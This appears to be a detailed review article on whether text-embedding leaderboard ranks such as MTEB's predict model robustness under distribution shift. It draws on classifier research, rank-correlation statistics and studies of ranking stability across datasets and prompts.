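# Do embedding leaderboards such as MTEB predict robustness under distribution shift?

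## How embedding models are ranked, and what it would mean for a rank to predict robustness

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. The model that produces it, called an encoder or embedding model, gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so a computer can compare meanings by arithmetic. Developers can choose among hundreds of encoders, and they often go by a model's rank on a public leaderboard, above all that of the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a collection of tasks on which anyone can score a model. A rank summarizes performance on the benchmark's own datasets, but the texts that users later feed to the model usually differ from those datasets in subject, language or style. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift, and they call a model robust if it keeps working well despite it. Asking whether a high MTEB rank goes with robustness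 combines two empirical questions, which can have different answers.

### What encoders are for

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The length of the list is fixed for each model, and in current models it is often between 1,000 and 5,000. Cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), is the usual measure of how close two embeddings a and b are, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

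Embeddings are best known for their use in search. The encoder embeds every document in advance and each query as it arrives, and the system returns the documents whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. The Decoder's *Perplexity open-sources embedding models that match Google and Alibaba* describes this as the first filtering step before a language model answers a question, so the language model never receives documents the encoder misses. Programs also use embeddings to sort texts into clusters, or as input to a small classifier that learns labels from examples. Some companies use them as filters. The email-security firm Abnormal AI reports in *How We Made Multilingual Embeddings Work at 60,000 Queries a Second* that it embeds every message it handles, over 60,000 a second at peak, and passes the embeddings to its detection models. Fraudsters have reason to change their wording, so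 the data such a filter receives is likely to shift.

### What MTEB measures

Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) argued in *MTEB* that researchers tested encoders on one or two kinds of task and that users then applied them blindly to others. Their benchmark covers 58 datasets across 8 task types: classification, clustering, retrieval, reranking, pair classification, semantic similarity, summarization and the matching of translated sentences. They ran 33 models on it, and none led on every type. ST5-XXL had the best English average, 59.5, but it scored 42.2 on retrieval, against 50.3 for SGPT-5.8B-msmarco, which its developer had tuned for search.

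In *MMTEB*, Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) enlarged the collection to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages and built several leaderboards from it. For the multilingual board, they started with 550 tasks and removed machine-translated datasets, those with unclear licences, and highly specialised ones such as code retrieval, which left 343. They then predicted each task's scores from the models' scores on the other tasks, removed the most predictable task, and repeated the process. They stopped when even the most predictable remaining task had a rank correlation below 0.8 between predicted and actual scores, or when they could remove nothing more without losing a language or a task type. About 130 tasks remained. This selection affects what a rank on the board can predict, because the board consists largely of tasks that rank models somewhat differently and holds little of the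 specialist material on which many users will run their encoder.

The scoring of a classification task shows what kind of generalization the benchmark tests. Banking77 is a dataset of questions from online-banking customers, each with one of 77 intents, such as activating a card. MTEB's procedure runs as follows:

1. The encoder turns the 10,003 training questions into embeddings. The encoder itself does not change.
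2. A logistic regression learns from these embeddings and their labels. It computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers for each intent and picks the intent with the largest sum.
3. The encoder embeds the 3,080 test questions, the fitted classifier labels them, and the share of correct labels (the accuracy) is the score.

Training and test questions both come from Banking77, so the score measures how well a small classifier on top of the encoder handles questions like those it was trained on. The procedure doesn't train the classifier on one bank's customers and test it on another's, though a firm that builds a classifier this year and runs it next year faces a similar shift. Separately, the encoder itself may have been trained on Banking77. MTEB publishes a zero-shot score, which is the share of a benchmark's datasets that a model did not train on.

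In retrieval tasks, the encoder embeds a set of queries and a collection of documents, and the program ranks the documents for each query by cosine similarity. The main score is nDCG@10, which is computed from the first ten results. Where documents are simply relevant or irrelevant, each relevant one adds 1/log₂(position + 1), and the program divides the total by the best total possible. For example, if a query has two relevant documents and they rank first and fourth, they add 1 and 0.43. The best order would rank them first and second, adding 1 and 0.63, so the score is 1.43/1.63, or 0.88. Since retrieval tasks have no classifier to fit, only the encoder, or any instruction its developers put in front of the query, can fail to generalize.

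### From scores to a rank

Harrier-oss-v1-27b, an open model from Microsoft's Bing team, ranked first on MTEB's multilingual leaderboard in early April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model*, though newer entries may have overtaken it. Its score depends on how the tasks are averaged. In October 2026, the model directory LLM Reference, in *Harrier OSS v1 27B*, gave it a mean of 74.27 over 131 tasks, but 64.20 if each task type counts equally.

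The averaging method can change the models' order as well as their scores. In the 2022 results, retrieval, classification and clustering made up 38 of the 56 English datasets and summarization only one, so a plain mean over datasets mostly reflects those first three task types. By that mean, SGPT-5.8B-msmarco beat MPNet, a much smaller model, 58.8 to 57.8. Averaging the same published figures by task type puts MPNet ahead, 57.5 to 57.2.

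Enevoldsen and colleagues rank models in another way, by Borda count, a method from the theory of elections. Each dataset acts as a voter and gives a model one point for every model it beats there. The size of the victory has no effect. An invented example with three models and four datasets shows how far this can part from the mean:

| Model (invented scores) | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Mean | Borda points |
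|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 62 | 55 | 30 | 57 | 6 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 54 | 58 | 63 | 5 |
| C | 75 | 57 | 50 | 54 | 59 | 1 |

Model A comes first by Borda count and last by mean. It wins three datasets narrowly and fails badly on the fourth, and Borda count penalizes a collapse no more than a near miss. This is a drawback for judging robustness, since a collapse on one unusual dataset may be the most useful result on the board. The count also depends on which other models are included. Adding two models that score slightly below C on every dataset puts B ahead of A by 13 points to 12, although the scores of A and B have not changed.

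Real leaderboards show milder versions of this. In Enevoldsen and colleagues' multilingual results, multilingual-mpnet-base ranks sixth, above multilingual-e5-small, even though its mean is lower (52.0 versus 55.5). It has the best pair-classification average of the twelve models compared but scores 39.8 on retrieval, where each of the top four scores at least 54. Researchers who correlate "MTEB rank" with another measure should state which of these ranks they used.

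### Kinds of shift

Studies of embedding models use "shift" to mean several things. The simplest is a change of subject, as when a team chooses an encoder from a leaderboard based mostly on general text and runs it on financial filings or chemistry papers. Another is a change of language. *MTEB-BR* (2026), a benchmark of 22 tasks in Brazilian Portuguese, makes it possible to check whether models keep their multilingual leaderboard ranks when tested only in that language. The wording can also change while the meaning and correct answer stay the same, as when a researcher paraphrases the items of an existing test. In retrieval, users may submit a new kind of query to the same documents, such as a long description of a problem when the benchmark has short factual questions.

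All these changes mainly alter P(X), where X is the text and P(X) describes the mix of texts that the system receives. In a Y|X shift, the same text comes to have a different probable label Y, or in retrieval, a document's probable relevance changes. Suppose a bank moves complaints about failed top-ups from its card team to its payments team. The message "my top-up failed" now has a different correct label. An encoder still gives that text the same embedding, so a classifier trained on the old labels will keep giving the old answer, whichever encoder it uses. A better encoder can help only if the text contains some hint of the change, such as a date or a place, and the classifier has had a chance to learn what the hint means. This is a reason to expect leaderboard rank to matter less under a Y|X shift than under a change of subject, but it is an argument from how the system works, and the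 effect still has to be measured.

Real shifts are mixtures. A new language brings new subjects with it, and a new subject often brings its own labelling habits.

### Does the order survive, and does rank predict the drop?

A model's shifted score is its score on the shifted data, and its drop is its ordinary score minus its shifted score. Predicting robustness could mean that the models keep their order under the shift, or that a model's rank predicts the size of its drop. The table below gives invented scores for five models before and after three invented shifts, with the drop in brackets.

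| Model (invented scores) | Ordinary score | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 74 (6) | 66 (14) | 67 (13) |
| B | 76 | 68 (8) | 64 (12) | 68 (8) |
| C | 72 | 62 (10) | 62 (10) | 60 (12) |
| D | 68 | 56 (12) | 60 (8) | 52 (16) |
| E | 64 | 50 (14) | 58 (6) | 53 (11) |
| Rank correlation, ordinary with shifted score | | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rank correlation, ordinary score with drop | | −1 | 1 | 0 |

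Shifts 1 and 2 leave the order of the models unchanged, so the top-ranked model is still the best choice under both. But its score drops the least of any model under shift 1 and the most under shift 2. Shift 3 mostly preserves the order, but a model's rank does not predict how much its score drops.

The two questions are linked in one direction. If higher-scoring models always lose less under shift, their order stays the same, because a model that starts higher and loses less must also end higher. The reverse does not follow, since the order can stay the same even when higher-scoring models do not always lose less, as shift 2 shows. If two models swap places, the one that started higher must have lost more.

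Which question matters depends on the decision. A developer who has to deploy some encoder needs to know whether the models keep their order under shift. A hospital or bank deciding whether a system will still be good enough next year needs to know how far its performance will drop, since even the best available model may not be good enough. People who say that a leaderboard "does not predict robustness" often do not say which of the two they mean. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), who maintain the benchmark, suggest in *Maintaining MTEB* that models with lower scores might generalize better to data unlike the benchmark's. This is a tentative claim about order. The plot it accompanies shows benchmark scores against zero-shot scores and contains no results on shifted data.

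The drop is also the harder of the two to study. First, both scores must be on the same scale and come from the same task. Subtracting accuracy on a new dataset from a model's MTEB average is meaningless, so researchers who have only leaderboard positions and a new test can compare the order of models but can't measure drops. Second, chance can distort the results. A model that was lucky on the ordinary test has too high an ordinary score and therefore too large a drop. This alone raises the correlation between ordinary score and drop, and it can make the top models look fragile when they were only lucky. Effective robustness, which measures how far a shifted score lies above what the ordinary score would predict, is one attempt to compare models more fairly.

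### Two measures of agreement between rankings

Most of the studies report either Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau. Both run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, with values around 0 when the two rankings have nothing to do with each other. For n models without ties, let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. Then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

In shift 3 above, A and B trade places, and so do D and E. Four models each move by one rank, so Σd² is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

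Kendall's tau looks at pairs of models. With C the number of pairs that both rankings order alike and D the number that they order differently,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Five models make ten pairs. Shift 3 reverses the order of two pairs, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Tau is usually closer to zero than rho on the same data, so a tau from one study isn't directly comparable with a rho from another. If there are no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the probability that two models picked at random keep their order, which is 80% here.

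Both measures depend on the whole ranking, but a user mostly cares about the top of it. In shift 3, rho is 0.8 even though the leaderboard's top model is not the best one under the shift.

### How many models a test needs

Benchmarks have hundreds of models, but a study of robustness often tests a handful. What can a handful show?

Suppose that two rankings of four models are unrelated. Then each of the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders is equally likely, and exactly one of them agrees perfectly with the leaderboard. A two-sided test also counts the perfect reversal, so the p-value for perfect agreement is 2/24, or 0.083. With four models no result whatever can reach the customary 5% level. Five models have 120 orders, and perfect agreement gives 2/120 = 0.017. A single swap of neighbours, however, brings rho down to 0.9. Five orders agree at least that well (the perfect one and the four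 with one swap) and five more are their mirror images, so p is 10/120, again 0.083. The threshold falls quickly from there:

| Number of models | Smallest rho significant at 5%, two-sided |
|---|---|
| 4 | none |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 55 | 0.27 |

A non-significant correlation from five or seven models is not evidence that rank and robustness are unrelated. If a study of seven models finds a rho of 0.5, the approximate 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the true correlation could plausibly be anything from moderately negative to nearly perfect. Testing the same seven models on twenty datasets helps average out the quirks of single datasets, but the 140 results still come from only seven models and can't be treated as a sample of 140.

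The opposite problem arises at the other end of the table, where *MTEB-BR* could compare 55 models with the multilingual board. With that many models, a rho of 0.3 comfortably passes the significance test but is of little use to anyone choosing a model, so the size of the correlation matters more than its p-value.

These thresholds also assume that the models are independent, but on real leaderboards they often are not. In The Decoder's list of the ten best multilingual models, six places go to three families, Harrier, Qwen3-Embedding and F2LLM-v2, with two sizes of each. Models from one family tend to share training data and can be expected to fail on the same things, so ten models may provide only as much information as six or seven independent ones. The selection of models matters too. A study of only the top models compares ordinary scores that are close together, and small differences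 are easily reversed. In the invented figures for shift 3, rho is 0.8 across all five models, but a study that tested only A and B would find the ranking reversed.

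## Earlier evidence from classifiers: when ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Most of what researchers know about how ordinary performance relates to performance under distribution shift comes from classifiers, especially image classifiers. In many experiments, each covering hundreds of models, a linear function of ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift almost exactly. This pattern is called accuracy on the line. It is natural to expect it in embedding models too, but it has known exceptions, some of which arise from conditions that are common in text.

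### The ImageNet retest

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by the object they show. For most of the 2010s, developers tuned image classifiers against the same ImageNet test images, which raised the suspicion that the top scores reflected those particular images more than general skill. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took the images from Flickr, the original source, and from a similar period, and followed the original instructions to annotators. They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes.

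Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the new accuracies lay close to the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

The table shows six of the models, with the line's prediction for each.

| Model | Original accuracy (rank) | New accuracy (rank) | Drop | Predicted by the line | New minus predicted |
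|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9 (1) | 72.2 (3) | 10.7 | 71.8 | +0.4 |
| NASNet-A-large | 82.5 (4) | 72.2 (1) | 10.3 | 71.4 | +0.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 (21) | 67.0 (21) | 11.3 | 66.7 | +0.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 (43) | 61.9 (44) | 12.3 | 62.2 | −0.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 (64) | 44.0 (64) | 12.5 | 42.5 | +1.5 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 (65) | 24.1 (65) | 11.0 | 18.8 | +5.3 |

Because the slope is above 1, more accurate models tended to lose slightly less accuracy. The effect was stronger on CIFAR-10, where the slope was 1.69. The best model there lost 2.9 points, while one with an original accuracy of 85.6% lost 12.5. If years of tuning had only fitted models to the old test images, the newer models should have lost more.

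The size of the drop depended heavily on which images went into the new test. Recht and colleagues made three versions from the same pool of correctly labelled images. In one, an average of 93% of annotators had matched each image to its class, and models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. In the version reported above, the average was 73%, and models scored 11.8 points lower. For each version, a straight line fitted the relationship between models' original and new accuracy well.

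### Why a line, and on what scale

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, while stressing that it may not be the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each classifier j has a single skill sⱼ and labels an image correctly with probability Φ(sⱼ − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over all images gives

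accuracy = Φ((sⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The inverse function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, turns this accuracy back into a linear function of skill. The same holds for a second test with another μ and σ, so the two accuracies are linear functions of each other on the probit scale:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + v.

The derivation assumes that a single skill determines accuracy on both tests. If models also differ in another ability that matters only on the shifted data, their accuracies scatter around the line.

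The choice of scale matters for weak models. Fisher vectors, a method older than today's neural networks, reached 24.1% on the new images. The ordinary straight line predicts 18.8%, while a probit line through just ResNet-152 and AlexNet (u = 0.96, v = −0.31) predicts 25.0%. A fixed step on the probit scale equals the most percentage points near 50% accuracy and the fewest near 0 and 100%, which is why AlexNet lost more than both the strongest and the weakest model in the table. So even when models fit a probit line perfectly, their drops may not rise or fall steadily with rank.

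In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested the pattern on more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to large neural networks. They report an R² (the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for) of 0.997 for 1,060 models on another re-creation of CIFAR-10, and 0.984 for 162 models trained on satellite images and tested on images from later years. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

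### Effective robustness

If better models do better nearly everywhere, a high shifted score isn't evidence of any special robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore fitted a baseline β to standard models, giving the shifted accuracy to expect at each ordinary accuracy. They then defined

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy).

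They illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. Under shift, model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and model B's from 90% to 76%. With the ImageNet retest line as the baseline, the predicted accuracy under shift is 68.6% for A (1.11 × 80 − 20.2) and 79.7% for B, though B's value is an extrapolation because no model in the retest scored above 83%. A's effective robustness is +6.4 points and B's is −3.7, but B is still the better choice for the shifted data because its accuracy there is one point higher.

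Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, and robustness to artificially altered images predicted effective robustness on natural shifts weakly at best. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small and unreliable. On the ImageNet retest, one model trained on a Google collection of 300 million images was 1.1 points above the baseline, and another model trained on it was 0.23 points below.

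Effective robustness also depends on the baseline. Fisher vectors appear to have a value of +5.3 in the table above, but about −1 when measured against the two-model probit line.

### Text classifiers

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared thirteen language models on seven text datasets. They trained each model on one source and tested it on another, for example training on long amateur film reviews and testing on short professional ones. Models that scored about the same on the amateur reviews differed widely on the professional ones. On a sentence-similarity task, an older kind of neural network lost over 35% under shift, while RoBERTa, a model pretrained on a large body of text, improved slightly. Within the BERT and ALBERT families, larger models did not have smaller drops, and DistilBERT, a compressed version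 of BERT, was less robust than BERT. The researchers conclude that higher accuracy does not directly translate into smaller drops. They did not fit a line across models, so their results are compatible with a loose positive relation between ordinary and shifted scores.

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used more models, testing 21 pretrained models on 8 tasks. They fine-tuned 19 of them and only prompted the other two, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with examples. GLUE is a standard set of language-understanding tasks, and GLUE-X keeps its training data but adds 15 test datasets from other sources with the same kinds of label. For instance, a classifier trained to recognize sentiment in film reviews has to judge Amazon and Yelp reviews.

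In the published averages for the 19 fine-tuned models, the rank correlation between ordinary and shifted scores is 0.95, so the models' order changed little under shift. The correlation between ordinary score and drop is about −0.5, which means better models tended to lose less, with many exceptions. T5-small ranked 17th on the ordinary tests but had the third-smallest drop, 14.9 points. ELECTRA-base tied for sixth but lost 18.1 points, one of the three largest drops. All three sizes of T5 were among the four models that lost least, which suggests that the drop depends on a model's family as well as its ordinary score.

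Yang and colleagues report a linear relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift on most tasks, though its strength varies by dataset. They stress one exception, MRPC, which tests whether two sentences from the news are paraphrases. Their main text calls the relation on MRPC inverse, while their appendix calls it extremely weak, both there and on a similar task, QQP. But the scores in their tables give positive rank correlations, about 0.6 for MRPC and 0.7 for QQP. Those scores average over two shifted datasets per task, which could hide a reversal on one of them, but they are not good evidence that ranking by ordinary accuracy is misleading.

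### When the line weakens or reverses

Miller and colleagues found their clearest exception in Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images used to train classifiers to detect tumours. The test images come from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one.

Classifiers can also rely on spurious features, whose correlation with a label in the training data may not last. Suppose that a bank sorts messages into complaints and questions. Labelling messages by whether they mention the bank's app is right for 90% of last year's messages but only 30% of this year's, while reading them carefully is right for 80% in both years. A classifier that uses the app mention for a share w of messages and careful reading for the rest scores 80 + 10w percent on last year's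 messages and 80 − 50w percent on this year's. As w rises, accuracy under the shift falls by five points for each point gained on the ordinary test, so the line slopes downwards.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy under shift sometimes falls as ordinary accuracy rises. They took ten copies of an image network that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining, froze them, and trained thousands of linear classifiers on their outputs for Camelyon17. MTEB scores classification tasks in much the same way. Above a certain ordinary accuracy, the classifiers on a given network tended to do worse on the new hospital as they did better on the familiar ones. The paper also reports inverse relations on four of five further datasets, to varying degrees, and in published results on three tests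 of whether one sentence follows from another.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the standard classifiers trained for ten passes over the data and pooled the results across networks, the downward slopes disappeared. The remaining classifiers had similar ordinary accuracy but widely varying accuracy under shift. Discarding models with lower ordinary accuracy can also hide the pattern. But the Camelyon17 result compares different classifiers on one network, so it doesn't show that a lower-ranked encoder would have done better.

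Noisy labels can make spurious features more harmful. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which region and label were spuriously linked. Without label noise, ordinary and shifted accuracy rose together. When the researchers added heavy label noise and the models fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, the relation turned negative. It stayed positive, though weaker, when training stopped short of a perfect fit. To memorize a wrong label, a model has to use features unrelated to the task, and a shift can change those features. In a simpler simulation, more training data raised ordinary accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy. Embeddings carry the same risk, because a linear classifier on several thousand numbers per text can fit a few thousand noisy labels exactly unless its designer limits how closely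 it fits them.

A Y|X shift can leave the line straight and still change what a model's rank on ordinary accuracy predicts about its rank under shift. For example, a new policy might reverse the correct label for a share q of texts in a two-label task, regardless of whether a model had labelled them correctly before. A model with ordinary accuracy a would then score a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q. If q is 0.2, a score of 90% becomes 74%, and 70% becomes 62%. The better model still ranks first, but it loses 16 points while the weaker one loses 8. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, so chance can reverse the order more easily. If the policy reverses more than half the labels, the weaker model ranks first.

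Recent work also points to spurious features as the main limit on predicting performance under shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms that predict a model's performance on shifted data. The algorithms failed where groups in the data had strong spurious links between attributes and labels. Predicting within single categories removes those links, and the average rank correlations were then between 0.64 and 0.79. A good linear fit can also mislead, because models that give almost every text the same label can produce a spurious line. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) examines this problem in text embeddings.

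### What carries over to embeddings

The classifier studies make it plausible that encoders keep roughly the same order when a shift only makes a task harder, even if all scores fall a lot. They give less reason to expect a leaderboard rank to predict that order. The studies compare accuracy before and after a shift on the same task with the same labels, whereas a leaderboard rank combines many tasks, which may all differ from the user's. An average over many tasks could still predict the order if performance on all of them depended on one general skill, but in MTEB's first results the model with the best average was far from the best at retrieval.

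Encoders also differ in their training data far more than most of the classifiers did. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that changing only the size of a training set does not affect effective robustness. CLIP, which learned from captioned images rather than ImageNet's labels, lies well above the line for ImageNet-trained models. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, pretrained models sometimes stayed on the common line and sometimes formed their own. An encoder trained on financial filings may likewise do better on them than expected from its general rank.

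A line is also specific to one shift. A user with only a leaderboard and a new collection of documents can't draw one, because that requires scoring a range of models on labelled data from both distributions. Even a near-perfect line is little help in predicting which of two models with almost equal scores will do better after the shift. In the ImageNet retest, the models ranked first and fourth on the old images were 0.4 points apart there and tied on the new ones, where the margin of error was about 0.9 points either way.

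## How much the ranking moves when the data do not shift

Two models that swap ranks on shifted data might also have swapped on a second test without any shift. A model's leaderboard rank depends on which datasets the designers included, how they combined the scores, and which instruction they added before each text. To judge how distribution shift affects a ranking, a researcher first needs to know how much the ranking moves when only these choices change.

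### The ceiling on agreement between rankings

The reliability of a measurement is its correlation with an independent repeat. Suppose that a model's leaderboard score X is a true score S plus an error, and that its score Y on shifted data is a true score T plus another error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, they add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, but they do widen the spread of both. The correlation therefore shrinks, by what statisticians call the attenuation formula:

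observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

If the leaderboard has a reliability of 0.9 and a small shifted test has a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation should be the true correlation times the square root of 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.79. A true correlation of 0.8 then appears as about 0.64. Even if the shift left the true order unchanged, the researcher should expect to see only about 0.79. The formula is exact for correlations between scores and approximate for correlations between ranks.

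How reliable a ranking appears depends on what is repeated between runs. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for bibliographic data, ranks 24 embedding models on a subject task, using its own data and two natural collections. The median rank correlation between runs with different random seeds was 0.932 on one natural collection and 0.962 on the other. This noise limits the expected correlation between the two collections to 0.95. The observed correlation was 0.958, slightly above that ceiling because all these figures are estimates, so there is no sign that the two collections really order the models differently. For an earlier and smaller set of models, the correlation between the synthetic data and one of the natural collections was 0.777, far below a ceiling of about 0.98, so most of that disagreement is real. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) applies a similar check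 to reworded test items and finds that rankings from repeated runs agree with each other more than with the original ranking.

Changing only the seed is a lenient test of whether the ranking is stable, though. A user with private documents wants to know whether the ranking would hold with other datasets and instructions, and it changes more when those vary than when only the seed does.

Noise affects estimates of how much each model's score drops even more than it affects the ranking. Suppose that ordinary and shifted scores have the same spread, each have a reliability of 0.95, and correlate at 0.90. Subtracting one from the other removes most of the true variation, because the two scores share it, but keeps the errors of both. The reliability of the drop is then (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or 0.5, so the drop can be a poor measure of which model loses most even when each test ranks models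 almost perfectly.

### Other datasets and other ways to combine them

*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) recomputes MTEB's multilingual ranking under many alternative designs. It covers nine task types in English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish. The scores are from the leaderboard as of 26 December 2025, before newer models such as Harrier. For each task type, the paper includes only open models with a zero-shot score of 100%.

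Gjorgjevikj and colleagues clustered similar datasets before sampling, because groups of near-duplicates would dominate a simple random draw. They correlated the models' scores on each pair of datasets and put pairs with a correlation above 0.9 into one cluster. They then drew three subsamples, each with one randomly chosen dataset per cluster. French clustering, for instance, has four datasets. Three give similar model rankings and form one cluster, and the fourth forms its own, so each subsample contains the fourth dataset and one of the other three.

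They ranked the models on each subsample, and on the full set, with five methods from the theory of decisions with several criteria:

- A weighted sum averages the scores.
- TOPSIS measures how close a model comes to an imaginary one with the best score on every dataset, and how far it stays from one with the worst.
- VIKOR combines a model's average shortfall from the best scores with its largest single shortfall, so it penalizes a collapse on one dataset.
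- PROMETHEE II compares models in pairs, in two versions. In one, any win counts in full, which with equal weights gives the same order as Borda count. In the other, narrow wins count for less.

Each method ran with three sets of weights, making 15 schemes in total. The first set weights all datasets equally. The second, MEREC, gives more weight to datasets whose removal changes the models' overall results most. The third, CRITIC, gives more weight to datasets on which scores vary widely and correlate weakly with scores on the other datasets.

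The two robustness indicators are variances of a model's rank. Ranking-scheme robustness means that the rank varies little across the 15 schemes when the datasets stay fixed. Dataset-composition robustness means that it varies little across the subsamples when the scheme stays fixed. The benchmark often has too few datasets to test both, as a count over the 45 combinations of language and task type shows:

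| What the available datasets allowed | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Varying both the datasets and the scheme | 14 |
| Varying only the scheme | 14 |
| Nothing, since one dataset gives the same order under every scheme | 11 |
| No ranking, since there is no dataset | 6 |

The 14 full tests are also mild, because a subsample replaces a dataset with another that ranks models in nearly the same way and never drops a whole cluster. When datasets disagree more, as the ten for English classification do, each forms its own cluster, so none can be swapped. The method therefore shows how much redundant datasets influence the ranking, but gives much less evidence of how an unfamiliar dataset would change it.

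Within these limits the rankings were fairly stable. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues changed the clustering threshold from 0.9 to 0.85 or 0.8, which can change the datasets in the subsamples. The mean rank correlation between the resulting rankings stayed above 0.85 in every combination they could test, and was typically above 0.97 in retrieval. Because the subsamples share datasets, these values probably overstate the ranking's reliability. If the reliability were 0.85, the ranking's correlation with a shifted test could be at most 0.92, even if that test were perfectly reliable.

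Their comparison with MTEB's own ranking gives much lower correlations, such as 0.50 to 0.60 for English retrieval, but these do not measure reliability. English multilabel classification, in which a text can have several labels, has only one dataset, so all 15 schemes must produce the same ranking. Yet that ranking's correlation with MTEB's is only 0.57. Something other than the scheme must make the two rankings differ, perhaps the models or datasets used.

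The leaders differ by task type. Qwen3-Embedding-8B comes first in classification under every scheme in English, French, German and Spanish. The best retrieval models are smaller, such as bilingual-embedding-large, partly because the zero-shot condition changes which models compete. For matching translated sentences, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues count bge-m3 as fully robust in all five languages, although its rank varies substantially between schemes in German and Spanish. Ciancone and Schaeffer (2024) had also found no overall winner in *MTEB-French* among 51 models tested on French.

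Gjorgjevikj and colleagues looked for good all-round models by counting the task types in which each model reached the top ten. Only a few large models did so consistently. Llama-embed-nemotron-8b, an NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters, was the only one they call robust in all five languages, meaning that it was usually in the top ten, though not necessarily first. In English, it reached the top ten in eight of nine task types under most schemes, but in only five under those with MEREC weights. In Hindi and Spanish, which have datasets for seven task types, it did so in six, or five with MEREC. Qwen3-Embedding-4B matched it in English, French and Spanish. The researchers credit the NVIDIA model's stability to its broad training data and its training on matching pairs of texts, but they ran no experiment to separate these causes from others.

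### Other wordings of the instruction

Many recent encoders take an instruction, or prompt, before the text, such as "Retrieve text based on user query." MTEB runs each model with one prompt per dataset, supplied by the benchmark or the model's developer. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested how much the wording matters, using six models of up to about 0.6 billion parameters on eleven English datasets for retrieval, classification, clustering and semantic similarity. Three language models each wrote 15 prompts per dataset, and 38 to 45 remained after near-duplicates were removed.

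The typical effect was moderate. The standard deviation of a model's scores across prompts, divided by their mean, had medians between 2% and 6%, or 1.4 to 4.2 points for a model that scores 70. The effect was far larger on some datasets. On Touché 2020, a retrieval test about controversial questions, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B scored 69.9 with its default prompt and 38.3 with its worst, while bge-small fell from 57.6 to 0.9. But on IMDb film reviews, KaLM's best and worst scores were only 1.4 points apart. The three BGE models had the widest swings, up to 45% of the mean. Their developer supplies a single prompt, written for search, for all eleven datasets, so their reaction to other prompts may not be typical of models trained on varied instructions.

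Kostiuk and Enevoldsen report that any of the six models can rank first by Borda count with a suitable choice of prompts. They simulated giving a model its best prompt on each dataset while its rivals kept their defaults, and separately giving the rivals their worst prompts. The table gives each model's average rank over 1,000 resamples of the datasets and prompts.

| Model | All defaults | Own best prompts, rivals' defaults | Own best prompts, rivals' worst |
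|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| bge-large | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| bge-base | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| bge-small | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

Putting any given model first thus requires choosing bad prompts for all the others. A developer who controls only one model's prompts gains little if that model ranks in the upper half, partly because the default prompts there are already good. KaLM's default, for example, was its best prompt on six of the eleven datasets. In the lower half, bge-base and bge-small gain about one place. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen write that bge-large rises from fifth to third in this way, but in their resamples its average rank improves only from 4.05 to 3.90.

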